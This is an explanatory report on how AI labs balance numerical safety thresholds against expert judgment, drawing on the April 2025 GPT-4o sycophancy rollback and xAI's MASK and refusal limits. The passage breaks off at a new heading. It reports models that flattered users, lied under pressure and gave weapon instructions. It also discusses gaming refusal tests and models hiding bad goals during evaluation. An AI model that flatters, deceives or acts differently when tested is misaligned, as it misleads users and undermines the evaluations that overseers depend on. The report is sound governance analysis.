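# Target-setting versus expert discretion in internal safety governance at AI labs

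## Targets, thresholds and discretion: the basic ideas and who decides at AI labs

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies build the most capable AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models. For the most part, they decide for themselves when a new model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. In a typical case, someone has to approve or reject a finished model when most of the safety tests look fine but a few do not, two specialists disagree about what the bad results mean, and a competitor launched something similar last week.

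A company can reach that answer in two broad ways. Its leaders can decide in advance what result is good enough, express it as a number and hold their staff to it. Or they can choose people who know the risk well and let them decide when a case comes up. AI companies have been making such decisions for only a few years, so much of the evidence comes from hospitals, oil refineries, space agencies and nuclear regulators, which have faced the same choice for decades.

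### One limit, used three ways

Suppose a company keeps a list of 1,000 requests for help making chemical or biological weapons. Testers send each one to a new model, and the model gives a usable answer to 14 of them, or 1.4%.

If the safety staff only plot and discuss that rate each week, it is an **indicator**, a measure that people watch for information and that carries no automatic reward, penalty or action. If the rate rises to 3%, someone will probably ask why, but the rise doesn't count as a failure.

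Now the chief executive tells the head of safeguards to get the rate below 1% by the end of June, and will judge the department on whether it does. The same figure has become a **target**, a measurable result that someone is responsible for reaching by a set date. The head of safeguards will probably divide the job between two teams. The training team must bring the model's own dangerous answers down from 14 to 12, and the filter team must catch a quarter of those 12, which leaves nine. Splitting an organisation's target into smaller targets for each level below is called **cascading**.

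Alternatively, the company writes into its release rules that no model with a rate of 1% or more goes to customers until it has stronger safeguards. The 1% figure is then a **threshold**, a preset level of capability or risk that triggers a required action when a model crosses it. Missing a target means that someone has performed badly, whereas crossing a threshold requires action regardless of who is to blame. The distinction is less clear when a company has a launch date, because a release team that has to get the rate under 1% by the 30th is working to a target, even if the rules call it a threshold.

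**Discretion** is the authority to decide each case on one's own judgment rather than by a preset rule. Someone with discretion might read the 14 answers, find that 12 of them repeat a school textbook while two describe a production step that is hard to find elsewhere, and hold the model back because of those two. She could also hold it back at a rate of 0.2%. **Stop authority** is the narrower power to halt work or a release without first getting the agreement of those who want to proceed. An adviser can have discretion without stop authority if she is free to recommend anything but can't halt work or a release.

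### The case for each design

Safety work competes with product work for engineers and computing time, and when teams are busy, a numerical target with a deadline tends to protect it better than a general intention to be careful. In related research over many years, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found that people with specific, difficult goals usually outperform people told only to do their best. Targets also help teams coordinate, because the filter team can plan its work if it knows what the training team has to deliver. Finally, targets make it possible to hold someone to account. A board member who knows nothing about pathogens can check whether a test score is below a limit much more easily than she can check whether an expert's judgment was sound or was influenced by an approaching launch.

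The argument for discretion starts from knowledge that no measure captures. Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much of what matters for economic decisions is particular circumstances of time and place, which the people on the spot know but cannot convey to a central planner as statistics. Similarly, a tester who has spent three weeks with a model may notice that it behaves better when a request looks like an exam question. A person with discretion can take this into account even though nobody expected it and so no metric or existing rule covers it.

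Expert discretion is useful because numerical targets don't capture everything relevant, and targets are useful because experts can be tired, mistaken, or too close to colleagues who want to release a model.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The standard objection to targets comes in two versions from the 1970s, and people often run them together.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated what is now called Goodhart's law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Officials had found a seemingly stable statistical relation between interest rates and the demand for money, but it broke down when they tried to use it to guide policy. Goodhart concluded that any observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities try to use it for control. The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist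 Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, made a broader claim at about the same time. He wrote that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more prone it will be to corruption and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. His examples included contractors in Texarkana who taught the test items when their pay depended on pupils' scores, and police in Washington who recorded crimes as less serious ones when the government wanted the crime rate to fall.

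Goodhart's version says that a number can stop tracking what it stood for even when nobody is dishonest. Campbell adds that the work itself gets worse. Both can happen with the 1% limit. The safeguards team can train the model to refuse the phrasings on the list, so that the rate drops while an attacker who words the request differently gets the same help as before. This is **gaming**, improving the measured number without improving what it was meant to measure. The team can also make the model refuse anything that mentions a virus, which makes it much less useful to vaccine researchers. And its testers may quietly stop adding hard new requests, since every effective one makes their department look worse.

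Gaming can look innocent. If a model's true rate on requests of this kind is 1.4%, the measured rate will fall below 1% by chance on about one in nine fresh lists of 1,000 requests. A team that draws five fresh lists and reports the best result has a better than 40% chance of passing a model that ought to fail, even if it runs each test honestly.

Neither law gives the size of the effect. A target that people game a little may still do far more good than no target, and pressure can also distort judgment, leaving less evidence behind. A separate problem is **measurement error**, the gap between the measured risk and the true risk, which exists even when everyone behaves perfectly. It is a central variable in formal models of rules and judgment.

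### The general shape of a frontier safety framework

AI companies address these questions in a **frontier safety framework**, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests such models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have such a policy, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

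In a typical framework, the company names a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and describes a level of each that would call for stronger protection. It tests its models to see how close they are to those levels. When a model reaches one, the company has to put safeguards in place and satisfy someone that the remaining risk is acceptable. That last step may require a **safety case**, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

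AI labs' safety frameworks are built around thresholds, most of which are defined in words rather than numbers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places its main threshold for biological and similar weapons at the point where a model gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". No test measures this directly, so experts have to look at many results and decide whether the description fits. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. The company also sets earlier "alert thresholds" as a warning, but these too may draw on expert opinion as well as test scores. If a model reaches an alert threshold but staff judge that it is still far from the main threshold and that its risks remain acceptable, they may move the alert threshold.

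Google DeepMind mentions the refusal rate from the running example as one piece of evidence that attackers are unlikely to get through, alongside resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), but sets no figure for the rate. In the terms above, the rate is an indicator, which someone considers when they use their discretion to decide whether the model has met a condition.

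### Who holds which powers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, internal specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues then criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards.

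One important exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that its own model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The officer's duties also include approving relevant development and deployment decisions and making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Her approval role looks like authority to stop those decisions, but the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between her and the chief executive, so it is unclear how much power she would have in a dispute.

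OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff assesses safeguards. According to OpenAI's announcement of that version, the group can recommend anything from deployment to further testing or stronger protections. Company leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, so the group can use its discretion but cannot stop a deployment itself. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result.

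The committee has four members. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it can ask for a release to be delayed until certain protections are in place. According to *Who is Zico Kolter?*, the Independent article that carried the interview, the committee can also halt a release outright. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024, which observers took as giving it more independence. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses its powers regularly or has them only on paper.

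OpenAI's arrangements are also changing. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still applied the existing version in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the first model to reach the highest risk level. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. A later post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage. It says staff "may" take the resulting determinations to the advisory group, which leaves unclear which ones the group sees. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

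Google DeepMind publishes the least about who makes these decisions. Its framework, which the company still listed as the latest version in late July 2026, allows deployment of a model that has reached a danger level only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. It does not name an officer, committee or board for that role. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin, which seems fair, since the section is a single paragraph. Google (2026) is a little more specific in its report on responsible AI, which identifies a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. The framework still does not specify who could stop a launch if the people running the launch objected.

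### Mixed arrangements

None of the three companies relies purely on targets or purely on discretion, and hardly any organisation does. A threshold sets what must follow from a finding, but people decide whether to make that finding, and other people decide whether the response is good enough. Classifying a company as one or the other is therefore less useful than asking which decisions it has fixed in advance, by what measure, and who may depart from the result and in which direction.

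The labs' policies constrain different decisions. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind requires protections against misuse by customers only for external deployment. For models that could speed up AI research, it also requires protections for high-risk use inside the company, but not for further development. Anthropic has given up the preset tests of its early policy. It now promises to delay development or deployment in two situations that depend on its competitors, and otherwise says it would strongly consider a pause.

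A recent proposal shows how hard it is to choose a measure. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the industry to agree on shared capability thresholds, based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Perplexity is easy to compute, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that models make by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A perplexity threshold would be precise but only loosely connected to danger. The published scores also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

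The direction in which discretion can change a decision gets less attention than it should. A company could make caution easier to add than to remove by letting any senior tester hold back a model that scores under 1%, but letting only the board release one that scores over it. Anthropic's policy leans this way in one respect. The marginal-risk argument, which favours going ahead, needs approval from two additional bodies, while nothing in the policy prevents the company from pausing when no rule requires it. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendation whether it was to release or to delay. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each danger level but allows itself to accept less where it judges the protection adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. This discretion favours release, and when the comparison is with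 other companies, they can lower the standard by protecting their own models less.

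## When test scores and testers disagree: GPT-4o in April 2025 and xAI's numerical release criteria

In April 2025 OpenAI's leaders had to use this kind of discretion when test results favoured releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but some of the company's testers felt that something was wrong with it. OpenAI released the update, withdrew it within days and published an account of the decision that is unusually candid for an AI company. Four months later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried to settle part of the release decision in advance by setting numerical limits for its Grok models.

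### How OpenAI came to launch the update

In the last stage of training, OpenAI gives a model prompts, rates its answers and adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

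OpenAI then checked the update in four ways. It ran offline evaluations on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could get help causing harm, and a bad result could block a launch. Expert testers talked to the model at length, in what staff call "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated tests might miss. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version. OpenAI also had some evaluations of hallucination and deception, but it used these more as indicators of overall progress than to block launches.

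The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the truth. With no measurements to support the testers' concern, the company relied on the favourable results and released the update.

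OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began rolling users back to an earlier version, which took about a day.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update, and the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores went into the A/B test. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return rates had become an important measure under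 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. When he began tracking usage in 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH did too much to prolong conversations and was too lavish with praise.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model on people's ratings and then counted the same kind of ratings in its favour when testing it. A model trained to earn approval will do well in a test of approval, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Model Behavior's vibe check at least avoided this problem, since the team wasn't asking whether users liked HH.

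### How much the testers' unease was worth

OpenAI has since said that the launch was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. The case only partly supports the view that expert judgment should outrank test scores.

No target or rule forced OpenAI to launch. Its leaders used their own discretion when they gave more weight to the quantitative evidence than to the testers' judgment. Giving them more discretion would not have changed the outcome, because they were already free to wait. The testers' problem was that they had no authority to stop the launch.

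It is also unclear how much the testers knew. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts can both be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves but the formal review recorded only that something felt off. In that case, OpenAI had a fairly exact diagnosis that didn't reach the people making the decision, and it needed a better way to pass on warnings. If the testers had only a feeling, the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight.

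How much weight testers' unease deserves depends on how often it turns out to be wrong, and OpenAI has not published how many launches went well despite testers' doubts. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 100 updates have a serious hidden flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about eight of those 10 and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Only eight of their 35 warnings (23%) would be right. If they doubted only five of the sound updates, eight of their 13 warnings (62%) would be right. A company might well cancel a launch over a warning in the second case but not in the first. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, so even a complete record would be short.

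However, a warning that is usually false can still justify a delay. OpenAI could have spent another week finding out what felt off to its testers, though it presents its choice as one between withholding the update and deploying it. The delay would have done little harm compared with giving a flawed model to hundreds of millions of people.

Testers can miss problems too. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, but Sam Altman later wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included GG. Neither account mentions testers objecting to GG. This may be because people notice a sudden change in a model's manner more easily than a gradual one, and HH was a larger step than GG. There had also been a warning from users in March, when they sent Altman and other leaders puzzling emails saying that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Times found nearly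 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The article doesn't attribute these cases to HH, which was available for less than a week.

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before the launch but did not, which is the strongest reason not to treat this as a simple victory of judgment over numbers. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding such evaluations to its launch process. So the testers were useful mainly because they noticed a gap in the tests, which the company could then close.

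OpenAI also changed its rules, promising to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to block launches on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. This is a real shift towards discretion, but OpenAI gave no tester the power to halt a release and didn't specify how strong a qualitative signal has to be. Outsiders will also find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps the promise, because a launch it quietly postpones looks the same as one it never planned. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that it did so after internal safety tests, so the decision doesn't show how the company would treat testers' unease alone.

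### Daily users as a target

Return rates helped HH win in April, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that anyone had a numerical target with a deadline at the time. One came in October 2025, when Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, warning of the greatest competitive pressure OpenAI had ever faced. By then the company had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Turley wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

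No single team controls how many people open ChatGPT each day, so a goal like this won't have much effect unless the company divides it into targets for individual teams. The article doesn't describe how OpenAI divided it. One team might have to deliver part of the 5% by making answers faster, and another by making the personality warmer. The second team would have a reason to welcome the next version that felt like HH, even if its members had objected to HH in April.

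There was also some evidence linking heavy use to worse wellbeing. In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. This is a correlation, and lonely or distressed people may talk to a chatbot more. The target also counted people, not hours, so OpenAI could have met it by attracting new users who each asked a single question. The article reports no safety decision that the target changed, so the target is best seen as an example of the pressure under which OpenAI made later safety decisions.

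### xAI's two limits

xAI came to numerical limits late. It missed its own deadline in May 2025 for a final safety policy, as Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported, citing a study by the non-profit SaferAI that called the company's risk management "very weak". In July it released Grok 4 without the safety report that is standard in the industry, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. On 20 August xAI (2025) finally published a risk management framework with two numerical conditions for deploying a system.

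One condition for release concerned biological and chemical weapons. xAI had worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to build an internal set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

This number is sensibly connected to harm, because a model that refuses dangerous questions gives less help to someone building a weapon. But it counts trivial and dangerous answers alike, and it doesn't cover cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, where xAI relied on general refusals and on its own judgment that the risk was acceptable. AI Lab Watch (2025), in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, thought the answer limit was on the right track but pointed out that xAI hadn't said whether it applied to jailbreaks. If one jailbreak works on every question, a low average answer rate offers no protection against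 an attacker who uses it.

The review also reports that, about a week after xAI published the framework, Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for detailed procedures for making the nerve agent sarin. xAI had reported that the model answered at most 1% of harmful queries. Grok refused the same request a week later. One bad answer is compatible with a limit of 1 in 20, but it suggests that xAI's test questions may have been easier to recognise as harmful than real ones.

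The other condition was a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers also ask the model about the mammoths in a neutral setting to establish what it believes. If its neutral answers are consistent and its answer as the assistant contradicts them, that answer counts as a lie.

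The remaining answers aren't all honest. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied on 63% of the items, was honest on 14% and evaded the question or otherwise gave no clear result on the other 23%. A model could therefore meet the 50% limit while being honest on much less than half of the items.

xAI used MASK as its condition for the risk of losing control of a model. AI Lab Watch objected that the benchmark measures something else, namely whether a model puts following instructions ahead of honesty. A model with dangerous goals of its own would have good reason to behave honestly in a test and wait until after its release. The review concluded that the benchmark couldn't distinguish such a model from a safe one, and that 50% would be far too high a limit even for a relevant test. xAI's framework concedes part of this, since it warns that a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test.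 The measurement error here is much more serious than an imprecise score, because a model could improve on MASK without the risk of losing control of it changing at all.

### Releases under the limits

Within about a week of adopting the limits, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, which the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes as a fast and efficient coding model. Its dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%. xAI released it anyway and, according to AI Lab Watch, didn't directly acknowledge breaking its own policy. The company argued that the MASK result was not a serious concern because the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and few people would use it as a general assistant.

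That argument has some merit, since a test in which a model plays a zoo employee is probably a poor measure of the danger of a coding tool. An expert with discretion might also have released it. But AI Lab Watch noted that xAI had stated the limit without any condition about capability or use. xAI's policy did allow some flexibility elsewhere. In the December version, xAI (2025) says that the benefits of a release may conceivably outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. If a company can set aside a limit whenever it has a plausible reason, it is using the number as an indicator, even if it calls it a threshold.

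The breach shows a clear advantage of numerical criteria, because anyone could find it by comparing two public documents. AI Lab Watch did so, and The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) then reported the violation to a wider audience. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's promise to act on qualitative signals in a comparable way.

Later scores come partly from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* and The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* give the figures for two models in between.

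| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025, before the limits | 43% | MASK | xAI |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK | AI Lab Watch |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK | Microsoft |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK | The Decoder |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | "Modified" MASK | xAI |
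| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% | MASK-Rectified | xAI |

Grok 4 Fast exceeded the 50% limit on lying when it answered without reasoning first. A single limit doesn't catch a model that gets worse but stays under it. Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4 but stayed just under 50%, so xAI had no reason under the limit to hold it back.

Grok 4.1 is also the closest parallel to HH. xAI had a sycophancy test, which OpenAI had lacked in April. The test measures how often the model changes its answer to a factual question when a user suggests a wrong one. The rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without. The AI Track's *xAI Launches Grok 4.1 Fast* reports that users in xAI's trial preferred the new model 64.78% of the time. xAI had set no limit for sycophancy, and it released the model. The right evaluation is therefore not enough unless a bad result can stop a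 launch, or someone with the power to stop it takes the result seriously.

Grok behaved that month in ways that neither the limits nor the sycophancy test covered. VentureBeat's *Grok 4.1 Fast's compelling dev access and agent tools API overshadowed by* describes answers that called Musk as smart as da Vinci and fitter than LeBron James. Grok was often much more critical when people put Bill Gates's name into the same prompts. Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* compares how chatbots answered a fictional parent who wanted to stop an adult child from transitioning. ChatGPT 5.1 pushed back hard, whereas the article describes Grok as very eager to please.

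The two limits also didn't cover images. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, disclosed a wide range of legal and regulatory risks around Grok when it prepared to go public (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*). *SpaceX Lists Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as Regulatory Risk in IPO Filing*, from SOURCE // NEWS, reports that the company had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses by December, partly because of complaints about sexualised images that Grok had generated. This doesn't show that the limits made Grok worse, but it does show how much harm a company can run into in areas that its two chosen limits don't cover.

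The results for Grok 4.20 are more troubling for choosing one number, because a gain on MASK seems to have come with a loss that MASK does not measure. xAI suggests that the model's lower dishonesty rate may be due to better instruction-following, which the company says also made it more vulnerable to operators who instruct it to cooperate with misuse. When tested with such instructions, Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 32%, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1. On AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out plainly malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime, it violated the policy in 30% of cases. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported 14% for the earlier model with reasoning and 4% without.

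Outsiders also had trouble telling whether xAI was meeting the 1-in-20 limit. The card for Grok 4.1 reports answer rates of 7% with reasoning and 5% without, but for a broader set of requests that violate xAI's policy, so these rates don't show that the model exceeded the limit. For Grok 4.20, xAI wrote that its input filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, but gave no rate.

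### From two limits to an overall judgment

In August and December 2025, xAI wrote that it planned to add more thresholds. Instead, the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) dropped the two existing ones. The new framework refers to risk tiers and safety margins, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the evaluations were.

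xAI had removed numbers from its policy before. An earlier draft contained example thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version left them out. AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4's cybersecurity results were well above those thresholds by then. The reviewer charitably suggested that xAI may have thought the tests could no longer show that a model was safe. xAI could defend dropping the MASK limit in a similar way, since MASK reveals little about the risk of losing control of a model. But when a company removes a poor threshold without publishing a better one, outsiders lose a way to catch violations. The incentive to do this grew in September 2025, when California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. Breaking a 50% limit is much more visible than breaking a promise to use overall judgment. Whether this incentive influenced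 xAI is unknown.

xAI still reports a dishonesty score, but the test has changed. In MASK-Rectified, an answer no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. This corrects a real flaw, as the zoo example shows, but it also means that the 1.9% for Grok 4.6 isn't comparable with the 27% for Grok 4.20, let alone with the old limit. Within the new test, the rate had risen from 0.67% for Grok 4.5.

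The card for Grok 4.6 also says that the model scores below the framework's "safety thresholds" on knowledge that could help with biological or chemical weapons. The published framework, which the card cites for these thresholds, doesn't state them, so readers can't tell what score xAI would have considered too high. On one of the tests, a set of practical problems in virology, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% without its safeguards, while the human baseline xAI gave in April was 22%.

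## How measurement error changes the choice between rules and judgment

xAI had some reason to drop a limit on lying that revealed little about the risk of losing control of a model. But a bad measure doesn't make judgment good, because the people who judge may know just as little about the risk. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, first by asking how to reward work that an employer can only partly measure, and then by asking who should decide when the expert and the boss want different things.

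### Rewarding the part of the job that shows

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks. One of their examples is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which standardised tests cover, and also encourages curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss. If the school pays her for test scores, she earns more by drilling basic skills, so the bonus draws her effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

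Whether the bonus is worth paying depends on how much effort it diverts. If the worker doesn't mind risk, their formula for the best bonus comes down to this:

best bonus = value of one more unit of measured work − (value of a unit of unmeasured work × units displaced)

Suppose a safety team at an AI company works both to reduce the rate at which a model answers a fixed list of dangerous requests and to search for dangers that nobody has listed. A unit of work on the list is worth 1 and a unit of searching is worth 3. If each extra unit on the list displaces a fifth of a unit of searching, the best bonus is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If it displaces a third, the best bonus is zero. If it displaces half, the same calculation gives −0.5, so the company would want to penalise progress on the list. But the team could easily avoid the penalty by making its own results look worse, so the company's best option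 is to pay no bonus.

In this example, even a perfectly accurate answer rate may not be worth rewarding if the work behind it displaces something more valuable. Noise further weakens the case for a bonus when the worker dislikes risk, because it makes part of her pay depend on luck.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result concerns a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and the job is worthless if he neglects detail. If the builder can shift his attention freely, any bonus for finishing on time leads him to neglect detail entirely, so a fixed wage is best. The fixed wage works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra pay and will divide it as the employer asks. Safety work is less extreme, since a team that dealt only with listed dangers would still do some good.

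Pay in fast-food chains is another example. Franchisees typically keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties, whereas managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants usually get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The theory explains this difference by the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. A franchisee owns that value and has a reason to protect it, but a manager with a sales bonus might neglect it. The example lends only modest support to conclusions about safety, because other explanations are possible and it is about restaurants.

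The theory also applies to commercial targets. OpenAI's goal of 5% more daily ChatGPT users was easy to measure, and a reward for reaching it could draw attention away from safety work even if nobody had set a bad safety target. A company can therefore protect work it can't measure by weakening the rewards for competing work. It can also divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and offer strong rewards only to the first. In the example, one team would have a target for the answer rate, and another would search for unlisted dangers on a fixed salary.

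### How much a distorted target can achieve

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two properties. Its risk is how much it varies by chance, and its distortion is how far it rewards the wrong mix of work. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) works through a simple version of the model that quantifies the damage from distortion.

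The worker chooses an amount of effort for each of two tasks, a = (a₁, a₂). The other quantities are:

- **Value to the company:** f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂
- **Score on the measure:** g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂
- **Cost of effort to the worker:** |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2

If the company pays a bonus of s for each point on the measure, the worker does best by choosing a = sg. Value minus the cost of effort is then s(f·g) − s²|g|²/2, which is largest when the bonus is

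s = f·g / |g|²

The resulting gain is (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the company could observe and specify effort directly, it would ask for a = f and the gain would be |f|²/2. Dividing the first gain by the second gives cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) derives this squared cosine as the share of the attainable gain that the measure captures, building on Baker's use of the cosine.

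For the safety team, f = (1, 3), because searching for unlisted dangers is worth three times as much as working on the list. The measure covers only the list, so g = (1, 0). The best bonus is 1, and the team responds with one unit of work on the list and no searching. This produces a value of 1 at a cost of 0.5, a gain of 0.5. The ideal effort would be (1, 3), with a value of 10, a cost of 5 and a gain of 5, so the best target captures one tenth of the possible gain.

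Repeating the test won't help, because it reduces random error but leaves the angle unchanged. Gibbons concludes that "alignment is more important than noise". He also warns against choosing a measure because it correlates with what the company wants. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may both rise and fall with the business cycle, but paying managers for earnings can make them neglect the long term. Similarly, newer AI models might score better on a safety test and also be safer, but that wouldn't show that training a model to pass the test makes it safer.

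The figure of one tenth assumes that the two tasks are equally hard and that work on one doesn't make the other easier or harder. Budde shows that the squared cosine is correct only under these conditions. If working on the list makes searching easier, perhaps because both use the same tools, a target for the list works much better. With the effort assumptions from Budde's example, the share in the safety team's case rises from 10% to 48%. If the two tasks compete for attention, the target works less well, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

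The two models also differ in what they assume people do without a bonus. In Baker's model, they do nothing, so even a badly distorted target is better than none if the company sets the bonus correctly. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, they already do some useful work, so a target can make things worse. The second assumption probably fits safety researchers better, since many chose the job because they worry about the risks.

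Real targets usually reward reaching a fixed level rather than paying a bonus for every point. Gibbons notes that the worker's incentive disappears once she has passed that level. A team that has to get its answer rate below 1% by the end of June and reaches 0.9% in May gains nothing from further improvement.

### Comparing a rule with an expert

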